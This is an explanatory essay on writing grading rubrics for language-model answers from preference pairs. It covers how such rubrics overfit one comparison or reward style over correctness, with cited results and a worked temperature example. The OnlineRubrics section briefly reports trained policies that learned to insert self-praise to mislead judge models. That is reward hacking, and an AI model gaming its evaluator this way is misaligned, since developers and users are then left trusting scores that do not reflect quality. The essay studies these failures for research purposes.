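# Writing rubrics from preference pairs: overfitting to one comparison and mistaking style for quality

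## Rubrics, preference pairs and one worked example

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to educational measurement. In AI research, the work is usually an answer from a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. For a question about a painkiller, the criteria might be that the answer gives the maximum daily dose and that it warns about alcohol. An answer can pass or fail each criterion, or be scored on a graded scale. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse.

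Developers want rubrics because many questions have no answer key. A program can check a maths result against the known solution or run code against tests, but it can't check medical advice or a letter of complaint that way. The older remedy is to collect preference pairs. A person, or sometimes another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use a large stock of these pairs to train a reward model, which scores or ranks answers to provide the training signal for another model, the policy. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such reward models need a great many comparisons and tend to pick up incidental features of the data, such as answer length, formatting quirks or labellers' biases. They propose rubrics as a middle way between answer keys and bare comparisons. In their own tests,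 policies trained on rubric scores did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench than policies trained on a model's plain rating of each answer.

Good rubrics are expensive, though. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have a language model write the criteria. One common way is to show it a preference pair and ask what makes the chosen answer better. The result is a pair-derived rubric, which anybody can read. But it draws on the same kind of comparison that reward models learn from, so accidental patterns in the data can also end up in its written criteria.

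### From criteria to a score

Rubric-based training involves three roles. The rubric generator writes the rubric, the policy (the model being trained) writes the answers, and the judge decides whether each answer passes each criterion. Shan and Shao keep these roles separate in their formal definition. This is worth doing even when one model fills two of them, because a bad score can come from a bad criterion or from a judge that misapplied a good one.

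Gunjal and colleagues used a fairly typical set-up. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, produced 16 answers to each prompt. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer, and the training algorithm then shifted the policy towards the answers that scored above the rest of their group.

For a prompt x and an answer y, with k criteria, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer passes:

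r(x, y) = [w₁·c₁(x, y) + … + wₖ·cₖ(x, y)] / [w₁ + … + wₖ]

Here cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if the answer passes criterion j and 0 if it fails, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable, so a prompt with twenty criteria has the same maximum score as a prompt with seven. If all weights are equal, the score is the number of passes divided by the number of criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. With a single criterion, "matches the known solution", the formula reduces to the ordinary automatic check for maths.

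Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand for four labels: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). They word pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that a pass adds to the score. They write that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity, but the formula doesn't guarantee this unless someone chooses suitable weights. In their experiments the fixed weights were somewhat brittle, and they got their best overall results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10.

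HealthBench uses a variant with penalties. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or false content. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the scorer adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, divides by the sum of only the positive points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

Under any of these rules, anything the rubric leaves out doesn't affect the score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide, with a nine-point criterion for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, though one also explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds the irrelevant point that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid.

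### What the rubric generator sees

A generator that sees only the prompt has to infer what a good answer would need. Chen and colleagues call this route deductive, since the criteria follow from the task. It takes little effort but involves a lot of guesswork. Gunjal and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps by training policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing them on 1,000 others. The policy scored 32.0% when the generator had seen only the prompt and 35.9% when it had also seen a reference answer, about level with the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. They also tried one generic list for all prompts ("response is concise", "response contains correct information"), which did worse than criteria written for each prompt. They think generic criteria miss what the particular prompt requires. This finding favours specific criteria, which are also the most at risk of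 being too specific.

Another way to give the generator more information is to show it a preference pair. The generator contrasts the two answers and writes down what separates them, as in *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) supplies ready-made software for both this contrastive method and the prompt-only one. *CDRRM* (2026) describes the aim as a concise set of criteria that best explains the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. But a list of criteria can explain one verdict perfectly and still be based on the wrong differences.

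Criteria can also come from many pairs at once. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a dataset of 36,591 preference pairs, had a model propose criteria that distinguish the two answers in a pair, and merged the proposals into one shared bank. For a new prompt, a small selector picks six criteria from the bank before anyone has seen an answer. A criterion in such a bank has to work on more than the pair that suggested it, a requirement that a rubric from a single pair never has to meet.

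### Converting 68 °F

In this invented example, a user asks for 68 °F in Celsius. The method is to subtract 32 and multiply by 5/9, which gives 20 °C. The chosen answer opens with a greeting, lists the two steps, arrives at 20 °C and closes with an offer of further help. The rejected answer, "68 times 5/9 is 37.8 °C", is one plain sentence that leaves out the subtraction.

A generator that looks for whatever the chosen answer has and the rejected one lacks will produce the five criteria in the table below. Each has equal weight. Suppose we use the same rubric to score two answers to a new prompt with 50 °F, where the correct result is 10 °C. One answer gives this result in a single plain sentence that shows the subtraction of 32. The other multiplies 50 by 5/9, gets 27.8 °C, and includes a greeting, a list of steps and an offer of help.

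| Criterion | 68 °F, chosen (20 °C) | 68 °F, rejected (37.8 °C) | 50 °F, correct (10 °C) | 50 °F, wrong (27.8 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States 20 °C | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 2. Subtracts 32 before multiplying by 5/9 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 3. Lists the steps | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 4. Opens with a greeting | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 5. Offers further help | pass | fail | fail | pass |
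| Score | 5/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

The rubric looks perfect on the pair it came from, but on the new prompt it gives the wrong answer three times the score of the right one. The original pair could not have revealed this problem, because all five differences between its answers are consistent with the label, and the label records which answer won but not why.

"States 20 °C" is a case of overfitting to one comparison. For 68 °F it is exactly right, and it will correctly grade any other answer to that prompt. For 50 °F, both answers in the table fail it, and an answer that wrongly gave 20 °C would pass. A developer who writes a fresh rubric for every prompt won't grade a 50 °F answer with a 68 °F rubric, but criteria can reach other prompts in other ways, for instance through a shared bank or a generator that learned from earlier rubrics. A criterion can also be too narrow for its own prompt.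 "Does not give 37.8 °C" would have separated the pair just as well, but it would also have passed an answer of 36 °C from a model that subtracted 32 and stopped there. A criterion's transfer is how well it ranks other answers to its prompt, or answers to similar prompts.

The list, the greeting and the offer of help illustrate something else, which is mistaking style for quality. They are surface features: properties of presentation that can change while the content stays the same. There is nothing narrow about them. A judge can look for a greeting in an answer to any prompt whatever, so a check for over-specific wording would pass all three. And they do their damage without any change of prompt. Go back to 68 °F and take a plain, correct answer that shows the subtraction; it passes two criteria. A wrong answer with greeting, list and offer passes three. (The list of steps is admittedly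 arguable. For a pupil learning to convert temperatures it is part of the help, and for somebody checking the weather it is padding.)

Yang and colleagues published a very similar example. The correct answer to their question is "Canberra", but a response that gives it fails two style criteria, while an incorrect response passes both and scores higher. Their example is also an illustration, so it shows that the reversal can happen, but not how often.

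Fixing one of these failures does not fix the other. Rewording criterion 1 as "states the correct temperature" raises the correct 50 °F answer to 2/5, but the wrong answer still wins with 3/5. Deleting the three style criteria instead lets the correct answer win by 1/2 to 0/2, but one of the two remaining criteria still requires 20 °C, which no correct answer to the 50 °F question can satisfy.

Weights help only a little. If the stated temperature and the subtraction are essential and the three style criteria are optional, the values from Gunjal and colleagues (1.0 for essential, 0.3 for optional) give a total weight of 2.9. The correct 50 °F answer then scores 1.0/2.9, or 0.34, and the wrong one 0.9/2.9, or 0.31. One more optional style criterion that only the wrong answer meets, such as bold type for the result, would put the correct answer behind again. Whoever labels the criteria "essential"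 or "optional" must also already know which differences mattered, and the pair doesn't show that.

"Subtracts 32 before multiplying by 5/9" is the only one of the five criteria that separates right from wrong on both prompts, and it came from the same comparison as the greeting criterion. A generator that saw only the prompt might have written it, or might have settled for something like "uses the correct formula"; the rejected answer showed it the actual mistake. The criterion has flaws. It would fail a bare "10 °C" for not showing the working, and it would pass an answer that subtracted 32 but then multiplied incorrectly. Still, it identifies the step that the rejected answer got wrong, and that step is the same for every temperature.

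## The case for writing criteria from a contrast

Defenders of contrast have criteria like the one about subtracting 32 in mind. They argue that a rubric written from the prompt alone tends to list what is true of good answers in general, and that most of it is true of both answers when the two are close. Sun and colleagues say this happens because a model writing its own rubric aims to describe a good response, using standards such as clarity and completeness, while ranking two close answers requires criteria that distinguish between them. Their examples of such criteria are whether a safety caveat is present and whether the answer correctly handles a tempting counter-example.

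The scoring rule shows why this matters. For two answers y⁺ and y⁻ to the same prompt, the difference in score is

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = Σⱼ wⱼ·[cⱼ(x, y⁺) − cⱼ(x, y⁻)] / Σⱼ wⱼ

If both answers pass "is clear", that criterion adds nothing to the difference between their scores, whatever its weight. A rubric with only such criteria produces a tie. During training, the policy likewise learns nothing from a criterion that every answer in a group passes.

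A generator given a pair can at least pick criteria on which the two answers differ. The pair also gives it examples of mistakes that models actually make, like the missing subtraction.

### How far self-written rubrics fall short

The usual evidence for the complaint comes from a benchmark of deliberately awkward comparisons. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference label and a human-written rubric. They drew the pairs from existing public collections, which they considered mostly too easy, and kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of three ways:

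- The prompt combines several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for somebody's grandparents should avoid jargon, even if the user doesn't mention it.
- The rejected answer looks better than the chosen one, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has more elaborate formatting or sounds more confident.
- The final answer hides faulty reasoning. Here the team used judge models and kept examples in which they found at least two distinct kinds of error.

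For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote lists of yes-or-no criteria. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and dropped any criteria that were subjective or inessential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

The benchmark lets researchers keep the judge fixed and change only the rubric. When Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the judge agreed with the human label on 55.2% of pairs with no rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it had written itself and 83.1% with human-written rubrics. Guessing would give 50%. Self-written rubrics did not help the newer GPT-5.4, which scored 60.3% with them and 61.1% without a rubric. Zhang and colleagues had found similar results in their own runs. Their figures for GPT-OSS-120B are 56.4% and 84.7%, and across seven judges, agreement was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with self-written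 ones.

Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini got 48.0% right with four sampled rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, two criteria picked at random from the human rubric gave 75.4% accuracy, while a complete self-written rubric gave 58.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared criteria from five published rubric-generation methods with human-written ones. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched none of the human ones. They call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too strong, since a criterion can be sensible even if two annotators didn't think of it. But some individual failures are striking. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's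 rubric checks the calculation, so an answer that asks for the rate fails and one that assumes 3% passes.

The pairs are hard by design, and many were included precisely because the worse answer looks better, so 59% is weak evidence of how self-written rubrics do on ordinary comparisons. More importantly for the case for contrast, Zhang and colleagues hid the answers from the human annotators so that nobody could fit criteria to them afterwards. The 83.1% is therefore what people achieve without a contrast. The gap shows that models choose poor criteria when they work from the prompt, but not that a preference pair would supply better ones. The human result shows that good criteria can be written without a pair.

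A defender of writing criteria from a contrast can reply that people already know how answers tend to go wrong, and that a model might learn some of this from examples of better and worse answers. That seems plausible, but testing it requires experiments where the generator sees the answers.

### Turning differences into general principles

Liu and colleagues built their OpenRubrics dataset this way. They gathered preference pairs from public sources. For science and medical questions, they made their own pairs by having several models write answers and two existing reward models pick the best and the worst. The preferences in that part of the data therefore come from reward models and reflect any biases those models have.

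GPT-4.1-Mini then wrote a rubric for each prompt, following instructions with three steps:

1. Copy every explicit demand in the prompt, such as a word limit or a required format, into the rubric as a "hard rule".
2. Compare the answers and note each concrete reason why the chosen one is better. Notes can be specific at this stage. The example in the instructions is that the chosen answer correctly called Zeus a myth.
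3. Turn every note into a principle that would apply in any domain. A criterion that still mentions a name, a number or a particular fact is invalid.

In the 68 °F example, step 2 might produce the observation that the chosen answer subtracts 32. Step 3 would have to turn this into something like "carries out the steps of a calculation in the right order". Researchers disagree about whether such abstraction helps.

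Liu and colleagues used a consistency filter to remove some of the rubrics, then trained a generator on the rest. The generator, Qwen-3-8B, is an open model with 8 billion parameters. It sees only the prompt and learns to reproduce a rubric that a larger model wrote after seeing the answers, so the contrast between answers influences it only through the training data. Quirks of a single pair are hard to predict from a prompt, so the generator presumably learns what usually separates answers to prompts of that kind. Developers can also store the rubric for a prompt and reuse it for every answer.

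A second copy of Qwen-3-8B learned to judge answers with these rubrics. Together the two models form Rubric-RM-8B, which averaged 70.1 across reward-model benchmarks. The best baseline of similar size, RM-R1-7B, averaged 61.7, and a Qwen-3-8B without further training that wrote its own rubrics and then judged with them averaged 57.7. Policies trained with Rubric-RM-8B also improved, but by less. On HealthBench, a 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 when RM-R1-7B supplied the preferences.

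Liu and colleagues credit the 12.4-point difference between 57.7 and 70.1 to contrast and filtering. But the two systems differ in the contrast, the filter and the fine-tuning (further training on examples) of both models. An ablation, a test that removes one component and leaves the rest alone, would separate their effects. Liu and colleagues don't report an ablation that trains the same generator on rubrics GPT-4.1-Mini wrote from the prompt alone, or one that skips the filter.

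Imitation could also explain much of the gain. GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which produced the training rubrics and judgements, averaged 71.3 on the same benchmarks when Liu and colleagues used them directly. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate them could score close to 70 whether or not the rubrics came from a contrast.

The paper's two worked cases don't isolate the effect of contrast either. In one, the user wants a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models preferred the longer answer, but Rubric-RM rejected it for breaking the paragraph limit. In the other, the user asked whether carbon capture is a significant financial venture, and the deciding criterion was that the answer should state this outright. Both criteria are hard rules from step 1, which doesn't need a pair.

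### Profiling each answer first

*CDRRM* keeps the contrast but argues against asking for criteria in a single step, because that tends to produce long, repetitive rubrics. To test this, the researchers deleted a few criteria from each rubric in an existing dataset and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy was 95.65% before the deletions and never changed by more than 0.42 points.

Their alternative first diagnoses each answer separately. A large model, Qwen3-235B, chooses the relevant dimensions from a list of eight, including factual accuracy, format and conciseness. For each one, it records whether the answer passes, how severe any failure is, and a one-sentence claim specific enough to verify, such as "missing X" rather than "better quality". It must also quote the passage that supports the claim and point to the part of the prompt that makes the claim relevant. The model then receives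 both diagnoses and writes as few criteria as it needs to tell the answers apart.

In the 68 °F example, the profile of the rejected answer would record a factual error and quote "37.8 °C". A model that strictly followed the instruction to link back to the prompt would leave out the chosen answer's greeting, because nothing in the prompt relates to it, but models may not follow the instructions that strictly.

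One published case probably best illustrates what a contrast can offer. A user asks whether JavaScript is a back-end or a front-end language. The chosen answer is a short, correct paragraph, and the rejected one has headings and lists but breaks off mid-sentence. A one-step rubric covered the obvious points: JavaScript is mainly a front-end language, Node.js allows back-end use, and it can therefore do both. Both answers passed, and the judge picked the one with more structure. The rubric based on profiles required a complete answer that doesn't break off, and with it the judge chose correctly. Few people would think of that criterion from the prompt alone.

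The researchers also ran an ablation with Qwen3-8B as the base model throughout. It gives accuracy in per cent on three reward-model benchmarks:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric written from profiles | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The one-step rubric helped on RewardBench and made little difference elsewhere, while profiling added 6.8 points on average. The generator behind the last row was trained on only 3,000 pairs, and training on 1,000 gave almost the same result.

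This comparison is cleaner than the one from Liu and colleagues, but it isolates the effect of profiling and has no arm in which the generator works from the prompt alone. The *CDRRM* generator receives both answers, without labels, even at test time, so it writes its criteria while looking at the answers the judge is about to compare. A criterion can then raise accuracy without transferring to other answers. "Doesn't break off mid-sentence" decides the JavaScript pair but would be useless for ranking two complete answers to the same question. The 85.8% is good evidence that profiling finds telling differences within a pair, but weak evidence about how the resulting criteria would rank other answers.

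### Comparing answers while the policy trains

A contrast doesn't need preference labels. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had models write candidate answers of varying quality, then asked a language model to list the ways such answers could fail, and used that list as the checklist. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a policy trained on these checklists scored 78.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and one trained with Rubric-RM scored 79.5. On InfoBench, a similar test, the checklist policy led by 84.1 to 83.0, although it scored only 81.5 when Liu and colleagues evaluated it themselves. So candidates without preference labels did about as well as labelled pairs, at least for following instructions.

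All these methods fix the rubric before training starts, but the policy changes during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites earlier work in which policies learned to praise themselves, such as with claims that the following advice is the most relevant, and this often misled judges. A rubric author could hardly have foreseen this for every prompt. The limewater rubric, which gave both answers full marks, had a smaller gap of the same kind.

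The proposed method, OnlineRubrics, therefore adds criteria during training. It starts from a human-written rubric for each prompt. At every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to the prompt, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into new criteria with weights, and each one must rest on something in one of the two answers.
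3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt.
4. The judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the training algorithm updates the policy.

Nobody labels either answer as better. o3-mini's instructions are to find what separates "genuinely helpful responses from those gaming the system", so the method depends on the model's judgement of which differences deserve credit.

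The paper supports the idea with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the written rubric contains only some of them. Let g_U be the average update to the policy under the true reward, g_R the update under the written rubric, and w_I the weights of the missing criteria. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its parameters. The second is the total weight of the criteria the rubric leaves out. The two rewards differ only in these missing criteria, and each contributes at most its own weight, so the rewards differ by at most the total. Writing down a missing criterion therefore lowers the bound. But this assumes that every written criterion belongs to the true set. If o3-mini adds a criterion that rewards greetings,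 it introduces an error that the bound doesn't cover.

For the experiments, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, and AlpacaEval also has a version that corrects for length. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
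|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubric + criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human rubric + comparison with the initial policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human rubric + comparison with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the human rubric on every measure in the table. The gain on AlpacaEval is about 8 points before the correction for length and about 3 after it, so longer answers probably account for some of it. The human rubric on its own raised the raw win rate by 16 points but did not change the length-corrected win rate.

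The third training reward in the table comes closest to testing the effect of contrast itself, because o3-mini also proposed extra criteria but looked at one answer at a time. Comparing two answers gave scores 4 to 7 points higher on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, before any correction for length. Results were mixed on a separate set of expert science and maths prompts, where the policy's win rate was 57.1% with criteria from single answers, 61.0% with comparisons against the initial policy and 56.5% with comparisons against the previous step.

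Even this test changes two things at once. The single answers all came from the initial policy, so o3-mini was given no answers from the current policy and would have missed new habits such as self-praise. The advantage of the pairwise versions may come from comparing two answers or from using newer ones. The paper doesn't include a run that draws criteria from single answers by the current policy, which would separate these two explanations.

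## The objection that one pair is too little evidence

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, and any criterion that only the chosen answer passes explains the preference label equally well. All five criteria in the 68 °F example explained the label, but only one was useful on the next prompt. If most pairs are like this, a generator can't learn from a single pair which differences mattered.

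### How many explanations fit

A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the scale. Suppose answers vary in 20 features that have nothing to do with quality, such as whether the first sentence is a question. In any given pair, each feature has an even chance of favouring the chosen answer. After n pairs, the expected number of irrelevant features that have favoured the chosen answer every time is

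20 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Pairs | Irrelevant features that still fit (expected) | Chance that at least one still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2% |

The last column also assumes that the features vary independently. If two further differences matter, a single pair leaves about twelve candidate criteria, ten of which are accidental.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a feature has an even chance of favouring the chosen answer. If labellers like a feature, so that it favours the chosen answer in 80% of pairs, it has an 11% chance of fitting ten pairs in a row, and about two of 20 such features would survive. Adding pairs therefore rules out coincidences much faster than it rules out a steady preference for something like long answers. Requiring a criterion to fit every pair would also reject some sound criteria, because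 a sound criterion will sometimes favour an answer that lost for another reason.

The calculation also ignores the generator's prior knowledge. The label carries at most one bit of information, but the two texts carry far more. They suggest possible criteria, and the language model has to choose among them using what it learned in training, such as that a greeting doesn't make a temperature correct. This should work well for unit conversion, but there is less reason to rely on it for medical advice or letters of complaint.

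Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found in *C2* that, for most pairs they tested, a model could write some rubrics that led to the correct verdict and others that led to the wrong one. They took 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated answers, and showed a model each prompt and both answers without the label. The model wrote 16 rubrics for each pair and then judged the pair with each of them. If no rubric led to the correct verdict, or none led to the wrong one, they repeated the sampling up to five times. They found both kinds of rubric for 4,903 pairs (98%) with the open model Tulu3-8B and for 4,648 (93%) with Qwen3-8B.

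For nearly every pair, then, the same model could produce a rubric favouring either answer. Some of these reversals may come from an unsteady judge rather than the rubric's content, since small models can change their verdict after almost any change to their instructions, and a reversal could easily occur by chance in up to 96 attempts. A generator that knows the label can discard rubrics that favour the wrong answer, but it still has to choose among all those that favour the right one.

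### What the consistency filter checks

*OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* both try to remove bad rubrics with a consistency filter. A judge compares the answers again using the rubric, and the rubric stays in the dataset only if the verdict matches the label.

Liu and colleagues define their version for a ranked list of any length. M answers give M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give six. The judge must get at least half of the comparisons right. Two answers give only one comparison, so the rubric scores either 0 or 1, and the filter only checks whether the rubric reproduces the label that the generator started from. All five temperature criteria would pass, and so would a rubric consisting only of the greeting, the list and the offer of help.

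The filter catches rubrics that point to the wrong answer. It is much worse at catching rubrics that have no effect, because the judge may find the better answer without help. If a judge gets 80% of pairs right on its own, about 80% of rubrics with no effect will pass. The filter also tests the rubric as a whole, so a rubric with one decisive criterion can pass even if all its other criteria are bad. *CDRRM* reports a deletion study in which removing criteria hardly changed a reward model's accuracy, as we would expect if many of the criteria contributed little.

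Kawabata and Sugawara use a stricter rule. They measure the judge's margin, which is the log-probability it gives to the correct verdict minus the log-probability it gives to the wrong one. Let m(r) be the margin with rubric r and m₀ the margin with no rubric. The rubric counts as helpful only if

m(r) > max(0, m₀)

To pass this test, a rubric has to improve on what the judge could already do, but that improvement is measured on the same pair the generator saw. The researchers then keep whichever of the 16 rubrics has the largest margin on that pair, which could easily favour criteria that fit no other pair.

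Better evidence within the pair doesn't solve this either. *CDRRM* describes its profiles of the two answers as a way to isolate the causal factors behind a preference. But the required quotes can show only that a feature is present in an answer, not that it decided the preference.

### General criteria and concrete ones

One response is to forbid narrow criteria, as the abstraction step in OpenRubrics does. That rules out "states 20 °C", but it also leads the trained generator to write broad principles. For the request for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, these include "maintain a consistent tone", original expressions and no unnecessary elaboration. For the question about carbon capture, they include clear structure, concise language and a balanced analysis. None of these decided the verdict in either case.

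This complicates the argument for writing rubrics by comparing responses, because a rule that turns every observed difference into a universal principle can produce the same generic virtues that a rubric written from the prompt alone would list.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It trains a policy on prompts without an answer key, contrasting an answer from a stronger "teacher" model with one from the policy and assuming that the teacher's is better. Its instructions require the generator to put all the details needed for grading into the criterion itself. They accept "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding", which the judge can check by looking for that explanation, but reject "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation" because the judge would have to know the science.

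Concrete criteria seem easier to apply consistently. The researchers measured how well four judge models agreed with a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 on criteria that contained their own answer and 0.61 on criteria that required the judge to know the answer. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 59 criteria of the second kind, against 5,327 of the first, but all four judges agreed more with Claude Sonnet 4 on the first kind.

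Concrete criteria have a drawback too, as one of the published examples shows. A user asked for a component in Angular, a web application framework, with a form for editing a user profile. The generator's criteria required a `getErrorMessage()` method and an interface with six named fields, including a date of birth, none of which the user had asked for. A good form without that method would fail, so the criterion is too narrow even for its own prompt.

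QUBRIC tries to avoid the problem by changing the prompt. A model extracts key points from several teacher answers, picks one or two, and rewrites the prompt as a scenario in which those points are the only valid core answer. For example, a vague question about machine-learning trading becomes a case about a trader whose model does well on past data but loses money in live trading. The rubric can then require the answer to identify the leak of future information into the training data. This makes concrete criteria fairer, but it doesn't help anyone who has to grade answers to the original question.

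Whether a criterion is too specific depends on how the developer will use it. Kawabata and Sugawara show a problem that asks for the least possible sum of two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112. The right answer is 72, and the rejected answer gave 120 because it overlooked one pair of factors. One criterion checks for 72 and names 120 as an example of a wrong value. It is about as good as a criterion can be for scoring more answers to this problem, but it would be useless in a bank of criteria for number problems. Another criterion from the same rubric requires the answer to consider every valid pair of factors, and it could be used in such a bank once someone removed the particular numbers.

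Developers can also combine general criteria with prompt-specific ones. The QUBRIC reward gives 30% of the weight to criteria that apply to every prompt and 70% to criteria for the particular prompt. On a private benchmark of 200 shopping conversations, a policy trained only on prompt-specific criteria scored 69.7 for helpfulness, compared with 54.8 for one trained on automatic checks. But it recommended duplicate products more often (13.2% of the time, compared with 2.8%) and invented product identifiers more often (29.5%, compared with 11.3%). Adding five general criteria lowered helpfulness only slightly, to 68.8, and reduced the two error rates to 1.6% and 7.7%. These are the company's own tests on its own data, but they suggest that general criteria are worth keeping to catch faults that comparing responses to one prompt doesn't reveal.

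### When a rubric makes the judge worse

A bad criterion could be harmless if judges ignored it. Kawabata and Sugawara tested this on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected answers have the more polished style. They sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They then took 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and at least one poor one (rated 1 or 2). The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent:

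| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |
| Rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |

With a poor rubric, both judges did more than 10 points worse than with none. This result is somewhat circular, because GPT-5 was given both answers when it rated the rubrics, and its instructions reserve the lowest rating for rubrics that would lead to incorrect judgements. Its ratings are therefore partly predictions of the result. I still expect the basic finding to hold, because a judge that ignored its rubric would score the same in every row.

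On average, a random rubric made little difference. Most barely changed the judge's confidence, and for Tulu3-8B, harmful changes clearly outnumbered helpful ones.

C2 addresses this problem by training the generator to favour helpful rubrics over misleading ones, and the judge to decide first whether a rubric is reliable and to judge without it if not. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, the Qwen3-8B version of this judge was right 70% of the time, against 52% for a judge not trained to reject rubrics. The Tulu3-8B version gained less (46% against 39%), and when nine in ten rubrics were good it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, apparently because it rejected useful ones. Replacing the C2 judge lowered accuracy more than replacing the C2 generator.

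The two authors then annotated 80 rubrics from the untrained generator and 80 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. A rubric could have several errors:

| Error | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a key requirement | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Includes irrelevant criteria | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Contradicts itself | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Too vague to apply | 33.8% | 5.0% |
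| Adds requirements beyond the prompt | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| No error | 35.0% | 52.5% |

Training made the rubrics better overall, mainly by removing vague criteria, but the error that the objection predicts became more common. Kawabata and Sugawara think the generator sometimes adds requirements that the prompt doesn't contain to sharpen the distinction between the two answers. That makes sense, since they trained it on rubrics chosen for how strongly each separated a pair. But the increase, from 10 rubrics to 15, is small enough to be chance.

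### Whether many pairs average out the quirks

OpenRubrics has a defence that C2 and CDRRM lack, because its trained generator receives only the prompt, while theirs also receive the two answers that the judge is about to compare. If one rubric in fifty for a certain kind of prompt asks for a greeting, a generator that learns from all fifty will give that criterion a low probability. The OpenRubrics generator also picks the most probable next word at each step, so rare criteria should mostly drop out. Each training rubric still comes from one pair, but no single pair has much influence on what the generator writes.

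This reply works well when accidental differences vary from pair to pair, but poorly when they all lean the same way. If chosen answers are longer in most training pairs, a demand for thorough detail becomes easy to predict from the prompt, and the generator will learn it. Liu and colleagues warn that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models. Averaging can also remove useful information, because an unusual mistake in one pair is as hard to predict from the prompt as an unusual greeting.

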